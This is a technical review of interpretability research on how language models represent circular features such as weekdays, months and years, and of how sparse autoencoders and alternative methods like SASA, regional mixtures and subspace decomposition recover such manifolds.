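Engels and colleagues grouped about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and looked through roughly half of the clusters. Three formed clear circles, one each for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. The circles appeared in the second and third principal components. The first tracked how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone than a flat ring.

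They then scored all 1,000 clusters, averaging *S* and *M* over several planes of neighbouring components. They ranked the clusters by (1 − *M*) × *S*, and also by a second formula based on each cluster's place in the separate rankings for the two indices:

| Cluster | Rank by (1 − *M*) × *S* | Rank by the second formula |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 9 | 8 |
| Months | 28 | 105 |
| Years | 15 | 12 |

All three rank in the top 3% by the first formula, so the indices clearly detect something about circles. But Engels and colleagues had already found these three by eye, so the ranking is more a test of the indices than a discovery. Someone working down the list would also have to check 25 other clusters before reaching the months, and many more with the second formula.

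Mistral's dictionary was too large for the same clustering algorithm, so Engels and colleagues linked each direction at layer 8 to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected roughly 2,000. Only the clusters for days of the week and months stood out. A threshold that was too low merged everything into one cluster, while one that was too high split the weekday cluster. Seven directions spaced evenly around a flat circle have a cosine of 0.62 with their neighbours, so the links between them would be kept at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

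### Why the search found so few circles

Engels and colleagues give four possible reasons why they found few multi-dimensional features. They may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters. Most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions. The clustering may be too weak to find some of them. Finally, there may not be many such features in the model.

A shortage of features is probably not the whole explanation. Levy and Geva later used probes across nearly all layers of Mistral 7B and found a circle for each digit of a number, but the inspected clusters had shown no such circles. Either the digit circles were in the other clusters, or the method missed them.

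Some evidence also suggests that features can have more than two dimensions. Representations of stars and cities seem to lie on spheres, and Haiku represents character count along a curve that winds through six dimensions. The indices are a poor test for such shapes because Engels and colleagues computed them one plane at a time. A sphere projected onto a plane fills a disc, and one coordinate of a point in a disc reveals much less about the other than it would on a ring.

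Some high-scoring clusters may also have structure that is hard to recognise. In GPT-2's clusters for "such" and "B", the points partly grouped by the next token. Engels and colleagues suggest these could be belief states like those in the small transformers trained on hidden Markov models.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how the directions divide up a curve, and whether their similarity is a good way to find the group. They assume that a hidden state is a sum of points, one on the manifold of each active concept. They distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold:

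- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of directions is active all over the manifold, with about as many directions as the manifold's subspace has dimensions.
- **Shattering:** each direction covers its own stretch, and directions for different stretches are rarely active together.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping directions are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

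A dictionary is scored by adding directions one at a time, always choosing the one that explains the most remaining variance, and recording R² for each group size. If the dictionary has captured a circle, two or three directions should be enough to reach a high R².

They first tried this on artificial data containing 48 known manifolds (circles, spheres, helices and others) in 128 dimensions, using an autoencoder with a dictionary of 512 directions. The autoencoder captured the manifolds best when it used about four directions at a time. With fewer it shattered them, and with many more it diluted them.

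They then trained autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For manifolds such as days, colours, temperatures and years, R² levelled off only when the group of directions was much larger than the number of dimensions the manifold needs, which indicates dilution. Individual directions responded mainly to particular weekdays. For years, many responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others represented the decade. The reconstruction still contained the geometry, although no single direction revealed it.

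Bhalla and colleagues also tested five ways of deciding which directions belong together. They took the three most useful directions for days, for colours and for temperature, and checked whether each measure sorted the nine directions by concept. The cosine similarity that Engels and colleagues had relied on failed. Two measures based on when directions are active gave the clearest groups. One was how often one direction is active when another is. The other came from the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets:

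$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + h_1 s_1 + h_2 s_2 + \dots + J_{12}\,s_1 s_2 + J_{13}\,s_1 s_3 + \dots$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of a pattern $s$ of active and inactive directions, where $s_i$ is 1 if direction $i$ is active and −1 if not. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often direction $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if directions $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after accounting for all the other directions. A strong coupling of either sign suggests a shared manifold. For example, a direction for Monday and one for Thursday belong to the same manifold even though they are almost never active on the same token.

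This comparison is unfair to cosine similarity, though. The clustering in Mistral links neighbouring directions into chains, so Monday can join Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday. With only three directions for the whole week, most of those links are missing. Three evenly spaced directions on a flat circle have a cosine of −0.5 with each other, and at least six are needed for neighbours to reach 0.5. Cosine clustering can therefore work when the dictionary splits a circle finely, as it did for the weekdays, but will fail when the split is too coarse.

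Bhalla and colleagues ran the Ising method on a whole dictionary without labels and recovered manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias. They also found one they had not been looking for, which encodes how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The weekday circle is not among the manifolds they list, although cosine clustering had found it in two other models. They describe this kind of grouping as a workaround, because directions that respond to several concepts blur the pattern of activity.

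The manifolds seem more stable than the directions. Directions from different autoencoders matched poorly, but their activations along a given manifold matched well. The directions depend on the autoencoder's design and training run, while the manifold comes from the model.

### How much of the dictionary can one manifold use?

The more directions a sparse autoencoder uses to cover a common circle, the fewer it has left for rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this becomes a serious problem. They assume that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each direction helps represent only one feature, so the problem reduces to dividing *N* directions among the features.

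Suppose the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and *n* directions reduce the loss on a feature to $n^{-\beta}$. (These α and β have nothing to do with the starting day and the number added.) A small β means that additional directions keep helping for a long time. The number of features that receive at least one direction then grows as

$$D(N) \propto N \;\text{ if } \alpha < \beta, \qquad D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} \;\text{ if } \beta < \alpha$$

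With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed only one direction. A dictionary of 100 million directions found just 3 million features, and the other 97 million directions all went to the manifold.

It isn't clear whether real autoencoders behave this way. Activation frequencies in autoencoders for Gemma 2 suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, if each direction corresponds to one feature. Training on points from hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05. Together these values would put the dictionary in the wasteful regime.

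But all points on a hollow sphere are the same distance from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving once the autoencoder had about two directions per dimension, one positive and one negative. They consider this case more realistic, and GPT-2's cone-shaped weekday cluster supports that view. The Gemma dictionaries also contained few near-duplicate directions, but an autoencoder for an image model contained many more. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

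### Giving each feature a subspace

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace feature splitting to the use of single directions. Their first argument counts how many directions a dictionary needs. If only one may be active at a time, 16 directions are needed to come within 0.1 of every point on a circle of radius 1, and at least 200 for a sphere. In general, for a feature with *d* dimensions, radius *t* and at most *k* active directions, the number needed to keep the error below ε is at least

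$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where *C* is a constant. Once *k* reaches *d*, only *d* directions are necessary. Real autoencoders use dozens of directions for each hidden state, so this argument alone doesn't force them to split a circle.

The second argument concerns the penalty on the sum of the activations. If two perpendicular directions span the plane of a circle and activations can have either sign, the penalty reduces both activations by λ. This leaves an error of λ along each direction, or 1.41λ along the diagonal. A new direction on that diagonal would reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the two original directions are therefore never the best dictionary when a third is available. By their argument, the splitting continues until neighbouring directions are separated by an angle of about λ/*t*. The number of directions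 for a feature with *d* dimensions is then on the order of $(t/\lambda)^{d-1}$.

This seems to conflict with the two directions per dimension that Michaud and colleagues found, but the proof assumes a fixed radius and the best possible activations for each point. A real encoder activates a direction when a single weighted sum passes a threshold. Suppose a direction becomes active when a point's coordinate along it exceeds 0.45. At radius 0.5, it is active for points within 26 degrees of it, but at radius 2, for points within 77 degrees. One direction therefore can't cover a narrow arc at both small and large radii, which may be why splitting stopped in those experiments.

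Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, SASA, replaces single directions with groups of directions. For GPT-2, it has 2,048 groups of six directions and represents each hidden state using the ten groups with the largest activations. A penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature, the best solution puts the whole feature into one group.

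They score SASA partly on absorption, which occurs when a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one already includes its information. For example, a direction for words that begin with "s" might stay inactive on "short" because the direction for "short" already encodes the first letter. When every design was trained on the same data, SASA's mean absorption on GPT-2 was 0.046, compared with 0.114 for the best standard autoencoder. SASA explained slightly less variance, 98.9% compared with 99.3%.

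Its evidence on calendar circles is weaker. One group of six directions responds to days, months, years and seasons, whereas the clusters found by Engels and colleagues used 35 directions for days, months and years. The single group reduces splitting but merges three circles that the clusters had kept apart.

To show that the group preserves the order of the months, Dalili and Mahdavi fitted a linear map that sends the 12 month averages as close as possible to evenly spaced points on a circle. With six coordinates and only 12 points, this fit would explain about half the variance even for random vectors. They then averaged the fitted months to show the seasons in order, but that order follows from the order of the months. A fairer test would fit the map on some months and predict the others. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't reveal how the values are arranged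 inside it.

Goodfire has proposed a similar method, block-sparse featurizers, whose basic units are also subspaces. On artificial manifolds, it recovers the true shapes much better than a standard autoencoder does.

### Regions and partitions

Adding up features is not the only way to describe a hidden state. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, assume that hidden states gather in regions, each with its own few directions of variation:

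$$h \approx \mu_k + W_k z$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of region *k*, the columns of $W_k$ are its local directions, and *z* gives the position within it. This established statistical model is called a mixture of factor analysers. Training maximises the probability of the observed hidden states, and the model assigns each state to the regions most likely to have produced it. Shafran and colleagues used up to 32,000 regions with ten local directions each, for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others covered a theme such as films.

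In intervention tests of where a model stores a variable, the regions did better than large sparse autoencoders. They also beat a strong supervised method on five of eight tasks and were often competitive with distributed alignment search, which uses labels. In most settings, moving a hidden state towards a region's centre also steered the model better than autoencoder features did.

These scores don't measure whether a single region would capture the whole of a known circle. One region could hold all the days of the week as a ring within its ten local directions, or each day could have its own region. In the second case, someone would still have to work out which regions belong together. Shafran and colleagues found that broad concepts such as emotions do spread over several neighbouring regions.

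*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the whole space into subspaces of several dimensions, chosen so that hidden states are as close as possible to their nearest neighbours within each subspace. If the prompts combine seven days with ten numbers, a subspace that holds only the day has seven distinct positions, so every prompt has neighbours at almost the same point. A subspace that mixes the day and the number has 70 positions, so the nearest neighbours are further away.

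Huang and Hahn judge the result by whether the subspaces are interpretable and how little the subspaces depend on each other. Because the subspaces divide up the hidden state's space, their dimensions can't add up to more than those of the hidden state. Dividing the space this way is a stronger assumption than superposition, which allows many more features to overlap slightly. Huang and Hahn say the division isn't yet fine enough. This matters for calendar words because a two-dimensional circle could be hidden in a much larger subspace.

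### Naming the concept but not its shape

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) describes a middle way between labelling everything and labelling nothing. The researcher supplies a value for each hidden state, such as the day, but doesn't specify what shape the values should form, such as a line or a circle. The method assumes that the hidden state is the sum of a part that depends only on that value and a part that depends on everything else. It uses the labelled examples to estimate a point for each value and a linear map from hidden states to the subspace that contains those points.

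Explanation via regression can do something similar with one-hot functions, which also don't fix the shape in advance. Both approaches work best if the value is independent of everything else in the text, as Modell assumes. In the weekday grid, the day is independent of the number added because every day occurs once with every number. Ordinary text doesn't guarantee such independence. For example, if half of the sentences about Sunday mention church and none of those about Monday do, the difference between the two averages will include half of the component for church, misplacing the estimated point for Sunday.
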